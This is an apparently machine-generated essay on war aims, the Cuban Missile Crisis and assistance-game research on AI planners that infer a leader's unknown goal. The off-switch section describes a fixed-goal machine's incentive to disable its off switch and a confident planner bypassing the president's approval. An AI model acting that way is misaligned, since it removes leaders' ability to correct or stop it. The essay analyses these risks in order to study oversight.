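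Elkus (2014) doubts that working backward from a goal suits most wars. *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End* borrows a scheme from the defense scholar Christopher Paparone that sorts problems by how tractable and how ambiguous they are. Moving an army across an ocean is a tractable problem, and planners can calculate a good answer. When allies or ministers disagree about what the problem is, they have to negotiate. For the largest and most ambiguous problems, Elkus recommends "good enough" solutions and constant rethinking, because the problem may never end. Crane, writing for the Army War College after the September 2001 attacks, argues that the Army responded to Vietnam by turning back to conventional war, which built the force that won in 1991 but left it less suited to peacekeeping and counterterrorism.

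### What clear aims protect

Military effectiveness is the purpose that an uncertain planner threatens least. The worry is that it would hedge, splitting its forces between several aims and serving none of them well. Suppose the island staff can load every transport for a landing. That gives a 0.8 chance of success if the president wants a landing, but only 0.3 if the president turns out to want a long blockade. Splitting the ships gives 0.6 either way. If *p* is the probability that the president wants the landing, loading everything is better when

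0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) > 0.6

which means when *p* is above 0.6. A planner that is 90 percent sure would therefore concentrate its ships just as Weinberger would wish. It hedges only when it has real doubts, and in those cases a planner with a fixed aim would be gambling without knowing it.

Accountability to the public is at greater risk. If a president announces an aim, voters and Congress can later compare the result with the promise. An AI planner that infers the aim from private briefings represents it as a set of probabilities that few people outside those briefings will see. The government could then settle for whatever it got and say that this was the aim all along. The planner could make shifts in aims harder to trace, though it would not create the problem, since stated aims in the 2026 Iran war shifted without any such software.

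The danger for soldiers is that a commitment grows without anyone deciding it should. An AI planner that learns from approvals could speed this up. Each time the president approved another brigade, the planner would raise its estimate of the island's value to the president, and the next brigade would look easier to justify. Johnson's build-up in Vietnam went much the same way with human advisers. But holding to an old aim can also get soldiers killed. After China entered the Korean War in October 1950, General Douglas MacArthur protested that he would not order thousands of men to their deaths in a policy "vacuum". Washington had been trying to eliminate the North Korean regime, and according to Vego, it did not return to the limited aim of restoring the old border until May 1951.

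One safeguard would be a dated public record of war aims. Whenever the aim changed, the government would publish the new one, the reason for the change and the name of the official who approved it. The AI planner could propose an entry when its estimates changed, but could not act on a new aim until a leader had signed the entry. Voters could then see, for example, that "defend the harbor" in March had become "destroy the neighbor's fleet" by June, which would do much to restore accountability.

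Public disclosure would not work equally well for every kind of aim. A government that published the losses it would accept for the island would show the neighbor how many soldiers it had to kill to win. Some aims also depend on secrecy. Vego describes Anwar Sadat's purpose in attacking Israel in 1973 as creating a crisis that would open the way to negotiations, and Egypt could hardly have announced that on the first day. In a workable version, the government would publish its aim unless the aim depended on secrecy, and would tell a few legislators its limits on losses in confidence.

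Leaders would also have reasons to keep the entries vague. Vego notes that politicians often avoid putting their ideas on paper because opponents can use them later. He also observes that a narrowly worded aim is hard to abandon, so a precise public entry could keep a president fighting for an aim that is no longer worth pursuing.

A record alone cannot bring soldiers home either. Entries could expire after a set time unless leaders renewed them, much as the War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a president 60 days to use force without Congress's approval. Shultz disliked that deadline, as he disliked the public quarrel over Lebanon, because an enemy who knows the date can wait for it.

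## How aims and options changed together in the Cuban Missile Crisis

Weinberger and Shultz disagreed about whether a government may use force before it has settled its aim. In October 1962 President John F. Kennedy had to settle his aim while Soviet crews were installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Between October 16 and October 28 he went from planning to bomb the missiles to ordering a naval blockade, and then to making a private bargain with Moscow. Historians can trace these changes closely because he taped many of the meetings. According to Welch and Blight's *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, nobody else in the room knew about the taping, except possibly his brother Robert, the attorney general.

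### From a strike to a quarantine

Kennedy first met his advisers on October 16, two days after a U-2 spy plane photographed the launch sites. The group, later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, had about a dozen members, plus anyone else Kennedy wanted to hear from. Secretary of State Dean Rusk offered two broad options: a quick strike, or a warning that gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to back down. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara set two conditions for a strike. It had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, and it had to hit airfields and possible nuclear storage sites too, which he thought might kill two or three thousand Cubans. According to the transcript at the JFK Library, Kennedy said of hitting the missiles, "We're certainly going to do number one," but he wasn't sure how large the strike should be.

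On October 18 analysts reported sites for longer-range missiles, which could reach most of the United States. McNamara now recommended nothing less than a full invasion, but by the end of the same meeting he was leaning toward a blockade. In between, the group had discussed what would happen after an attack. McNamara expected it to kill at least several hundred Soviet citizens and thought Khrushchev would have to respond strongly. Kennedy expected Khrushchev to seize West Berlin, where the small American garrison would fight and lose. When Kennedy asked whether that meant a nuclear exchange, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, guessed that it did. Kennedy then restated the problem as finding the action that made a nuclear exchange, "the final failure", least likely while holding the alliance together. Near midnight he dictated a note saying that opinion had switched to a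 blockade. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) includes the note alongside the day's transcripts.

Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs the next morning for 45 minutes. They wanted a massive air strike without warning. He told them that an attack would give the Soviets a clear line to take Berlin, and that he would then have no answer except nuclear weapons. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force disagreed. He thought a blockade would lead to war anyway and called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". He also warned that the missiles would disappear into the woods. They were far too large to hide there, but officials took a few more days to realize this. General David Shoup of the Marines asked why missiles in Cuba were worth attacking when the Soviet Union had long had more missiles aimed at the United States from its own territory. Kennedy largely agreed, and said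 the missiles in Cuba added to the danger but did not create it. He thought the main argument for acting was political.

Near the end, General Earle Wheeler of the Army suggested that if there was to be military action, Kennedy agreed with the Chiefs. "Yeah," said Kennedy. After Kennedy left, with the recorder still running, Wheeler told the others it was apparent from Kennedy's earlier remarks that he really wanted the blockade. Shoup pointed to what Kennedy had said about Berlin. The generals had learned more from the danger Kennedy kept raising than from his answer to a direct question. An AI planner that took the "yeah" at face value would have concluded that he did not want the blockade.

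Historians disagree about whether the Chiefs changed Kennedy's mind. Sheldon Stern, in History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)*, thinks Kennedy met them to reveal his decision, not to consult them. But Naftali and Zelikow find that he was less sure of the blockade afterward. Before leaving town, he asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, to keep the air strike available as an option. His doubts may have come from the Chiefs or from Bundy, who had decided overnight that he favored a strike.

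The National Security Council met on October 20 to choose a response. By then 16 missiles could be fired within about 18 hours of an order, so McNamara's first condition for a strike could no longer be met, but nobody ruled out a strike. According to the JFK Library's *Minutes of the 505th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), participants also had different aims. McNamara wanted to stop more missiles from arriving and negotiate the removal of those already in Cuba. Robert Kennedy spoke of a last chance to destroy Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader, along with the missiles. Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to end the threat without casualties.

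Kennedy chose the blockade as a first step and narrowed the aim. He said he could live with Soviet bombers in Cuba, but not with the missiles. If the Navy stopped fuel as well as weapons, the blockade would seem aimed at bringing down Castro, so the decision about fuel was also a choice between two war aims. Rusk wanted to let fuel through for now, and Kennedy agreed to put the question off, possibly for a week. On October 22 Kennedy announced the blockade on television and called it a "quarantine", the word Rusk preferred.

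### What the strike would have involved

Kennedy wanted a small strike, but his planners kept showing him why it had to be larger. Aircraft or antiaircraft missiles that survived the first attack could hit back, so striking one target meant striking others too. The plans counted sorties, or single flights by one aircraft.

| Date | Sorties | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| October 18 | About 50 | Known medium-range missiles |
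| October 18 | About 100 | Missiles and aircraft |
| October 18 | About 200 | Missiles, airfields and antiaircraft sites |
| October 20 | 800 | Cuban military targets generally |
| October 21 | 350 | Missile launchers and the defenses around them |
| October 21 | 500 | The same, plus fighters and bombers |
| October 27 | 1,080 on the first day | Missiles, with an invasion to follow |

The plan shrank on October 21 because Kennedy had told the planners the day before to attack only the missiles. General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the strike, brought him a missiles-only plan but recommended attacking the aircraft too. Kennedy agreed that a strike should probably include them.

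Sweeney's briefing also showed how little even a successful strike would settle. According to Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), officials assumed that Cuba held about 48 missiles, of which they had found about 30. Taylor could promise at best to destroy 90 percent of the known ones. The expected result was therefore

0.9 × 30 = 27 missiles destroyed, 48 − 27 = 21 left.

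Some of the missiles that survived an air strike might be ready to fire. Their crews would have ten minutes' warning of the first wave of aircraft and 40 minutes' warning of the second, while the final countdown took 20 to 40 minutes. Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all thought that one strike would require further strikes, and that these would lead to an invasion.

McNamara had warned on October 18 that every plan assumed an enemy without operational nuclear weapons. Washington never managed to check that assumption. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reports that Soviet warheads reached Cuba on October 4 and that American intelligence never detected them there. Portland State University's *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, citing the historian Raymond Garthoff and McNamara, lists 162 warheads, about 90 of them tactical (short-range, for battlefield use).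 Scholars still argue over the exact numbers and over who could have ordered the warheads' use. Americans learned about the tactical weapons only in 1992, when a Soviet general who had planned the deployment disclosed them at a conference in Havana.

Washington also badly undercounted the troops. McNamara told the council on October 20 that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. The true figure was 42,000, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Scholars Shed New Light on Cuban Missile Crisis*. Pentagon planners expected 18,500 American casualties in the first ten days of an invasion even without nuclear explosions, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2012). On November 2, after intelligence spotted a launcher for short-range nuclear rockets, Taylor told Kennedy that the invasion plans were adequate as long as nobody used such weapons.

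An AI planner that was unsure what Kennedy wanted would have had the same bad intelligence, so it would still have missed any hidden warheads. Its uncertainty about the aim would have helped only indirectly, by leading it to give more weight to plans that left room to stop.

### When the Navy had to ask

The quarantine began on October 24, and Kennedy kept every decision to board a ship for himself, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *25 Years After Blink* (1987). McNamara went to the Navy's command center in the Pentagon to find out what its ships would do if a Soviet vessel refused to stop. He told Admiral George Anderson, the chief of naval operations, that nobody would fire a shot without his authorization, and that he would talk to the president before giving it. Anderson was furious and replied that the Navy had been running blockades successfully "since the days of John Paul Jones"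 and would do the same with this one if McNamara did not interfere.

That is McNamara's version, from an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH. Anderson gave his own in an oral history. Its index at the U.S. Naval Institute (2018) describes the incident as "reported later by McNamara's people". Historians can't be sure of the exact words, but the disagreement can be understood without them.

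Anderson took the order to blockade Cuba as permission for the ordinary steps of a blockade, including warning shots. Under Huntington's model he was right, since running a blockade falls within a naval officer's expertise. McNamara was thinking about how a shot would affect Khrushchev, who needed time and a way to retreat. Firing across a ship's bow was routine for the Navy, but it might have ended the chance of a settlement. On McNamara's view, a subordinate has to ask before taking any step that could destroy something the leader is trying to preserve, even a routine one. An AI planner told only to stop the ships would have no reason to treat a warning shot as a step that needs approval.

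Consulting civilian leaders doesn't always help, though. Also on October 24, the Navy was tracking a Soviet submarine that had moved between two Soviet ships. It recommended signaling the submarine to surface and, if that failed, dropping small explosive charges until it did. McNamara explained this to the president, who covered his mouth with his hand, according to Robert Kennedy in the National Security Archive's *Document Friday* (2010). The Navy had brought the problem to its civilian leaders, as McNamara wanted, but they did not know that Soviet submarines in the area carried nuclear torpedoes.

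The clash McNamara feared at the quarantine line never happened. American newspapers reported that warships had forced Soviet vessels to turn around within a few miles of the line, but the journalist Michael Dobbs later found that Khrushchev had ordered the missile-carrying ships back some 30 hours earlier (Defense Media Network summarizes his research).

### The missiles in Turkey

Before Moscow had asked for any concessions, Kennedy had started to work out which ones he would make. The United States had about 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey, a NATO ally on the Soviet border. At the first meeting of the crisis, Kennedy asked how many there were. Two days later he said that removing them was the only offer to Khrushchev that made sense. On October 20 he agreed that the United States would eventually have to admit it was willing to withdraw missiles from Turkey and Italy, if Moscow raised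 the matter. But he sharply refused when Stevenson suggested also giving up the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba.

On October 26 Khrushchev privately offered to remove his missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning he also demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Most of ExComm opposed an open trade, fearing that NATO would think Washington had sold out an ally. Kennedy repeatedly said that a war over the Jupiters would be hard to justify. McNamara recalled in Time that the Chiefs recommended that afternoon that the United States attack within 36 hours. The same afternoon, a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot. ExComm had agreed days earlier that the United States should respond to such a loss by striking the battery responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait.

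In the evening President Kennedy sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Robert Kennedy offered a pledge not to invade Cuba and said the Jupiter missiles would leave Turkey in "four or five months", according to the Wilson Center. Moscow had to keep the part about the Jupiters secret. On October 28 Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

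The American aim had changed a good deal since the first meeting, where Rusk had wondered whether this was the time to get rid of the Castro government. On October 18 Bundy had been convinced that Castro would have to go whichever option Kennedy chose. In the end Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. His private pledge to remove the Jupiter missiles was a smaller concession than it may seem, since Khrushchev himself called it symbolic because the missiles were already obsolete. A public pledge would have hurt Kennedy more with his allies and with American voters.

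### A planner told to remove the missiles

If officials had given an AI planner the goal "remove the missiles" on October 16, with points for each missile gone, it would probably have started with the air strike, as Kennedy did. After learning that 21 missiles might survive, it would have moved to an invasion, the only military plan that could account for all of them. A quarantine would have earned no points, because it removes no missiles by itself. People can make the same mistake. Wheeler reasoned in much the same way on October 19, when he told Kennedy that nobody could be absolutely sure without occupying the island.

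If the planner could also propose diplomacy, it might instead have conceded too much. A trade could remove all 48 missiles without a shot being fired, and a planner that scored plans only by the number of missiles removed would have treated the US missiles in Turkey, the base at Guantánamo and Berlin as equally acceptable concessions. Kennedy was willing to give up the missiles in Turkey, but not Guantánamo or Berlin.

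A planner uncertain about its objective might have begun with three possible aims: remove the missiles at almost any cost, remove them without risking nuclear war, or use the crisis to bring down Castro. Kennedy's remark about "the final failure" and his willingness to live with the bombers would have favored the second aim. His hesitation over oil would have counted against the third. By October 20 the planner would have had good reason to prefer the quarantine and to ask about the Jupiters, a week before Khrushchev raised them.

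Any competent official would have told the first planner to avoid nuclear war, and a heavy enough penalty would have steered it away from the invasion, so defenders of fixed goals can object that this comparison is unfair. But the official would also have had to specify how much risk of war was worth taking to eliminate one surviving missile, whether the bombers counted, and how to value the Jupiters relative to Guantánamo. Kennedy answered those questions only when he had to consider an option that raised them. He surely wanted to avoid nuclear war from the start, but he seems to have decided what he wanted on Castro and the bombers along the way.

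### How far to trust the case

The crisis doesn't prove that patient discussion works, because the outcome also depended on Khrushchev's reply. If President Kennedy had invaded after two weeks of discussion, people might now cite the same meetings as an example of dithering. Soviet crews kept building during the quarantine, as Robert Kennedy had warned they would, so the Chiefs were right that waiting made a later attack more dangerous. Bernstein, in *Cuban Missile Crisis*, calls the President's offer on the Jupiters a "hedged promise" and finds that the documents don't establish what he would have done if Khrushchev had refused.

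The participants' recollections are not reliable either. The journalist Fred Kaplan called McNamara's a "self-serving travesty". History News Network quotes him to show that McNamara increasingly favored bombing and invasion after the first two days, though McNamara later presented himself as Kennedy's ally in avoiding war. This criticism seems too harsh for the first week, since McNamara argued for the blockade on October 20 and opposed an immediate strike on October 21, but it may fit the second week better.

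Even notes taken during the crisis are inconsistent. On the night of October 18, Kennedy dictated that Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary, was not convinced that any action was desirable. Two years later, after rereading his own notes, Lovett said he had urged a quarantine in that same conversation. The tapes are of limited help because the microphones missed many words, the October 18 night meeting that settled on a blockade took place in a room without a recorder, and Kennedy always knew when he was being taped. Stern, who has spent years with the recordings, points out in *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)* (History News Network) that transcribing them also requires judging what they contain.

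The Turkish missile trade is the hardest part to fit into a lesson about open discussion. Kennedy settled it in a small meeting with his brother and a few others, and most of ExComm did not know. Some officials kept the secret until 1989, when Dobrynin described the deal. The ten letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev don't mention it. An AI planner that studied those letters would have concluded that Kennedy won by standing firm and that he would never trade away an ally's missiles. A planner listening to the full ExComm on October 27 might have reached much the same conclusion. To identify Kennedy's aim correctly, it would have needed access to the small meeting, which Kennedy had strong reasons to restrict.

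### What thirteen days allowed

McNamara said on the first day that the Air Force could strike almost within hours. If Kennedy had had to decide that quickly, he would probably have ordered the strike he had just called certain. He had nearly a week instead because the discovery of the missiles stayed secret, which also let people change sides without embarrassment. On October 18 Bundy argued for doing nothing, and on October 19 he argued for bombing. Once Kennedy had spoken on television, giving way would have been far more damaging.

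Better software could have saved some time that week. The six U-2 flights of October 17 produced 28,000 feet of film, which analysts expected to take up to two days to read. An AI planner might have given Kennedy Sweeney's calculations on the first afternoon, which would have helped him. Delay was also dangerous because more missiles became ready each day.

Other parts of the crisis would have been harder to speed up. Kennedy needed to hear his own advisers say that a fight over Berlin meant nuclear war. Khrushchev needed time to turn his ships around and think about terms, and a coded message took five or six hours to reach him. The danger also continued after the two leaders made a deal. The National Security Archive counts the crisis as lasting 59 days instead of 13, because the last Soviet warheads did not leave Cuba until December 1. If Kennedy had attacked on October 16, the first Soviet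 response might have come from officers in Cuba who had nuclear weapons he didn't know about.

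## Assistance games: planning for an aim the machine does not know

A planner with three guesses about Kennedy's aim would have needed one rule for revising them as he talked and another for choosing what to recommend in the meantime. Computer scientists have worked out such rules for household robots and software assistants, where a wrong guess may waste no more than a cup of coffee. Their standard model is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) put in its usual form.

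### How the game works

In an assistance game, a human and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the aim that determines it.

| Part of the game | Symbol | In the island war |
|---|---|---|
| State of the world | *s* | Who holds the island, where the ships are |
| Human's action | *h* | The president answers a question, approves a plan or refuses it |
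| Machine's action | *m* | The planner drafts, submits or carries out a plan |
| Transition probabilities | *T* | How likely a landing is to take the airfield |
| Aim | *θ* | What the president wants from the war |
| Shared reward | *R*(*s*, *h*, *m*; *θ*) | How good a week of the war was, given that aim |
| Prior | *P*₀ | The opening situation and the probability of each aim |
| Discount factor | *γ* | How much less next month counts than today |

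At the start, chance picks an aim from the prior, and the president sees it but the planner does not. In each round both see the state of the world, both act, and each sees what the other did. They try to make the expected total payoff as large as possible:

E[*R*₀ + *γR*₁ + *γ*²*R*₂ + …]

In an assistance game, the machine helps the human get what they want without adopting those wants as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to get coffee for itself. Likewise, an AI planner that infers that the president wants the island back would try to recover it only because the president wants it.

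Because the human and the machine share a payoff, both benefit when the human teaches and the machine learns, even though nobody programmed either as a goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with a small game. A person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

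A human who understands the machine will therefore sometimes choose an action because of what the machine will infer from it. A president might reject a barely acceptable plan so that the planner does not draw the wrong lesson from an approval.

Computing the best pair of strategies is hard, but the 2016 paper simplifies the problem by proving that the planner needs to track only the current situation and its probabilities for each aim, not the rest of the conversation. However, the proof works out both players' strategies together, which assumes that an engineer could program the president as well as the planner. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this in practice.

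### Two aims and three options

A neighbor has seized the island, and the planner has narrowed the president's possible aims to two. It assigns probability 0.6 to aim A, restoring the border, and 0.4 to aim B, removing the neighbor's government. The forces can make a limited strike on the garrison, fight a broad campaign on the mainland, or hold their positions. The payoffs are in arbitrary units, with holding set at zero.

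| Option | Worth under aim A | Worth under aim B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited strike | 60 | 10 | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40 |
| Broad campaign | −100 | 80 | 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 80 = −28 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The broad campaign is worth −100 under aim A because a president who only wanted the border back would get a long war on the mainland instead. If the planner had to choose without learning more, it would choose the limited strike.

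A planner with a fixed scoring rule that gave the three options 40, −28 and 0 would do the same. When a machine cannot learn anything more about the goal, averaging over the possible goals produces the same behavior as being uncertain about them. Uncertainty about the goal matters only when the president does something that reveals more about it.

Suppose the president refuses to let drones fly over the neighbor's capital. The planner estimates that a president with aim A would refuse 80 percent of the time, and one with aim B 20 percent. Bayes' rule multiplies each aim's prior probability by the chance of the refusal under that aim, then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

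P(A | refusal) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.86

The limited strike is now worth about 53 and the broad campaign about −74. The president has said nothing about either of them.

The 80 and 20 percent have to come from a model of how people choose. A common one is

P(choice | aim) ∝ exp(*β* × value of the choice under that aim)

where *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choices are random, and at very high values the person almost never errs. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that a machine can interpret many kinds of behavior as choices of this sort, including demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and turning it off.

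A machine's model of people can assume too much competence or too little. In a navigation experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot did best when it modeled its teacher as good at choosing but not perfect. A robot that modeled the teacher as random learned nothing, and one that modeled the teacher as perfect couldn't distinguish between goals with the same best route.

### Written guidance as evidence

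Writing down an aim is also an action by the leader, so a planner can treat the document as evidence of the aim instead of as the aim itself. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) developed this idea for engineers who write scoring rules. In its example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep to dirt paths instead of grass. Her rule scores the target, dirt and grass but leaves out lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. A robot that takes her rule literally may later drive into lava.

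They assume that people tend to write goals that would produce good results in the situations they had in mind:

P(stated goal | true goal, intended setting) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the behavior that the stated goal produces in that setting)

The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true goal from the stated one. On a map without lava, a goal that penalizes lava and a goal that ignores it lead to the same driving. Alice's rule therefore gives no evidence about which she meant, and the robot should treat the penalty for lava as unknown. In simulations where lava covered 5 percent of the test map, robots that reasoned this way entered it much less often than robots that took the stated goal literally, but they did worse when a terrain classifier had already misclassified the lava as something safe.

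The same reasoning applies to the island. Suppose the defense ministry wrote "restore the border" into a contingency plan two years ago, when the forces could only hold or carry out a limited strike. The limited strike beats holding under both aims, so a government with either aim could have written those words, and the planner should stay close to 0.6 and 0.4. If the president writes the same words today, when the broad campaign is also available, they are strong evidence for aim A. To interpret guidance, a planner therefore needs to know which options its authors were considering.

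Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot act under this uncertainty by choosing the route that did best under the worst plausible goal. This keeps the robot out of lava, but it would also keep it away from an unexpected pot of gold. On the island, the worst-case rule favors the limited strike, which is worth at least 10. The rule would reject the broad campaign even if the planner were 99 percent sure that the president wanted the neighbor's government gone, because of the remaining 1 percent chance of −100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot could make better use of its uncertainty by asking the designer follow-up questions.

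### Why an uncertain planner submits its plan

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its own off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is turned off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a machine would leave the switch alone. In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human allow or stop it. Similarly, an AI planner can execute a plan, drop it or submit it for approval.

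Take the broad campaign alone, with no limited strike to fall back on, and a president who judges it correctly.

- Execute: 0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 80 = −28
- Drop: 0
- Submit: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 80 = 32

A president with aim A refuses the campaign and gets 0 instead of −100, while a president with aim B approves it and gets 80. The planner doesn't need to identify the president's aim beforehand, because the president approves the campaign only if it serves that aim. Submitting the plan is worth 32 more than dropping it, and dropping it is the planner's best option if it acts alone.

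For any plan, let *U* be its true worth to the president. The gain from submitting, compared with the better of executing and dropping, is

gain = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

The first term is what the planner would lose by dropping a plan the president would have approved, here 80 × 0.4 = 32. The second is the harm it would do by executing a plan the president would have refused, here 100 × 0.6 = 60. The gain from submitting the plan is the smaller of the two. Neither term can be negative, so submitting the plan to a president who judges correctly never does worse than acting alone. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result for a fully rational human who signals a preference to the machine.

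The gain shrinks as the planner becomes surer of the aim.

| Probability of aim B | Execute | Drop | Submit | Gain from submitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −28 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 62 | 0 | 72 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 78.2 | 0 | 79.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

A planner that is certain of aim B expects the president to approve the campaign, and one that is certain of aim A would drop it without asking. Neither expects the president's answer to improve its choice, so it would bypass the president if asking took any time or carried any chance of a mistaken refusal. A planner with a fixed scoring rule would do the same unless its builders separately required it to submit its plans to the president.

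Even a planner that knew the aim exactly could be uncertain about the war. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human may know a fact that the machine lacks. For example, the president may have heard through a private channel that the neighbor is about to withdraw. A planner that allowed for such facts would have a reason to submit the campaign.

The president's decision also has to depend on what the campaign is worth. If the planner treated approval as a coin toss, submitting would be worth 0.5 × (−28) = −14, and dropping the plan would be better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a robot that might be disabled by lightning, which gives the robot no information about whether its plan was good.

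In this model, a planner has no reason to ask before striking another country if the strike looks good under every aim on its list. The limited strike, for example, is worth 60 or 10 depending on the aim, so a president who judges correctly would approve it either way, and the gain from submitting it is zero. Governments would still want such strikes to require their approval, for reasons of law and accountability and because the list might be incomplete. Builders would have to add that requirement as a separate rule.

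They can't get the same protection by making the planner more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the off-switch paper's calculations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait for the human but less useful. The loss was larger when the machine had more actions to choose from, and a war planner has a great many.

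### From ten goals to a houseful

For years researchers tested assistance games on grids with about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues cut the computation by an exponential factor and removed the need to assume that the human was perfectly rational. Their method could handle larger problems, though these were still small.

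The biggest jump came with *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which built an assistant for the video game Minecraft. The assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the blueprint. The building space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, which allows more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

A standard learning method failed at this because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero instead uses a neural network to predict what the finished house looks like and what the person will do next, and a search program uses these predictions to choose a move. The assistant digs out a foundation after watching the person outline it. If it builds the walls too high and the person breaks one block, it removes the other extra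 blocks.

A simulated person building a house alone took 245 actions, each placing or breaking a block. With AssistanceZero's help, the person took 179, and the assistant built about 26 percent of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3 percent and saved the person only four actions. In a study with 16 real people, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper.

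The assistants' performance depended heavily on how the researchers modeled the human. Programs that chose moves to maximize the score were poor stand-ins for people. One finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent, and assistants trained with such programs did worst. The best stand-in combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded building sessions by five people. No president directs enough wars to provide comparable data for a war-planning assistant.

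*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a human and an assistant who learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run, its methods earn at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false. The human's preferences may change between rounds, but only in a sequence fixed before play begins, so the assistant's behavior can't influence them. Other work, such as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), adapts the game to language models that talk with a user.

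*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how a machine that learns about goals can still be impossible to correct. In its example, a person and a robot are building one of two four-block shapes, and two blocks are already stacked. The squat shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

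A standard robot assumes that the person builds as if alone. Someone who wants the squat shape has to place the block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape might start with either move. If *p* is the robot's initial probability for the squat shape, a block at the side raises it to

2*p* / (1 + *p*)

With *p* at 0.25, the result is 0.4, so the robot still favors the tall shape and puts the last block on top. If the person had started on top, the squat shape would have been impossible. Whenever *p* is below one third, nothing the person does can produce the squat shape.

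Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person anticipates how a standard robot would interpret each move. Someone who wanted the tall shape would start by placing a block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean the squat shape. A single move makes the robot practically certain of the goal, even one it initially gave a probability of 1 percent, as long as the person chooses almost perfectly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the method works in one round whenever each goal has its own signal and sending it carries no penalty.

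The robot can also find signals where there are none. Someone who wants the tall shape and places blocks without thinking about the robot will start at the side half the time, and the robot will then finish the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention earlier critics who worried about this sensitivity, and reply that their robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome.

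Both AssistanceZero and the one-round result concern small cooperative tasks, not war. In the house-building task, no enemy interferes, and the blueprint shows whether a block is in the right place. Signaling an aim in war also usually has drawbacks. A president who orders a smaller strike to make the aim clear to the planner gives up some military effect and may also reveal the aim to the neighbor.

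### What the model assumes about the leader

In the original game, the president has one aim, knows it from the start and keeps it. Kennedy seems to have settled on his aim regarding Castro only partway through the crisis, so the game would not describe his case accurately.

The president's aim also has to be among those the planner is considering. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) makes this point about robots that share control with a person and reason over a short list of likely goals. Suppose the president cares most about keeping the nervous ally, and even a limited strike would drive the ally away. A planner that knows only aims A and B can shift probability from one to the other, but it will never infer that the president cares most about the ally. If the president refuses the limited strike, the planner should suspect that its list is incomplete, since a president with either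 listed aim would have approved. Builders could assign some probability to "none of these", but the planner would then have to guess what each option is worth under an aim nobody has described.

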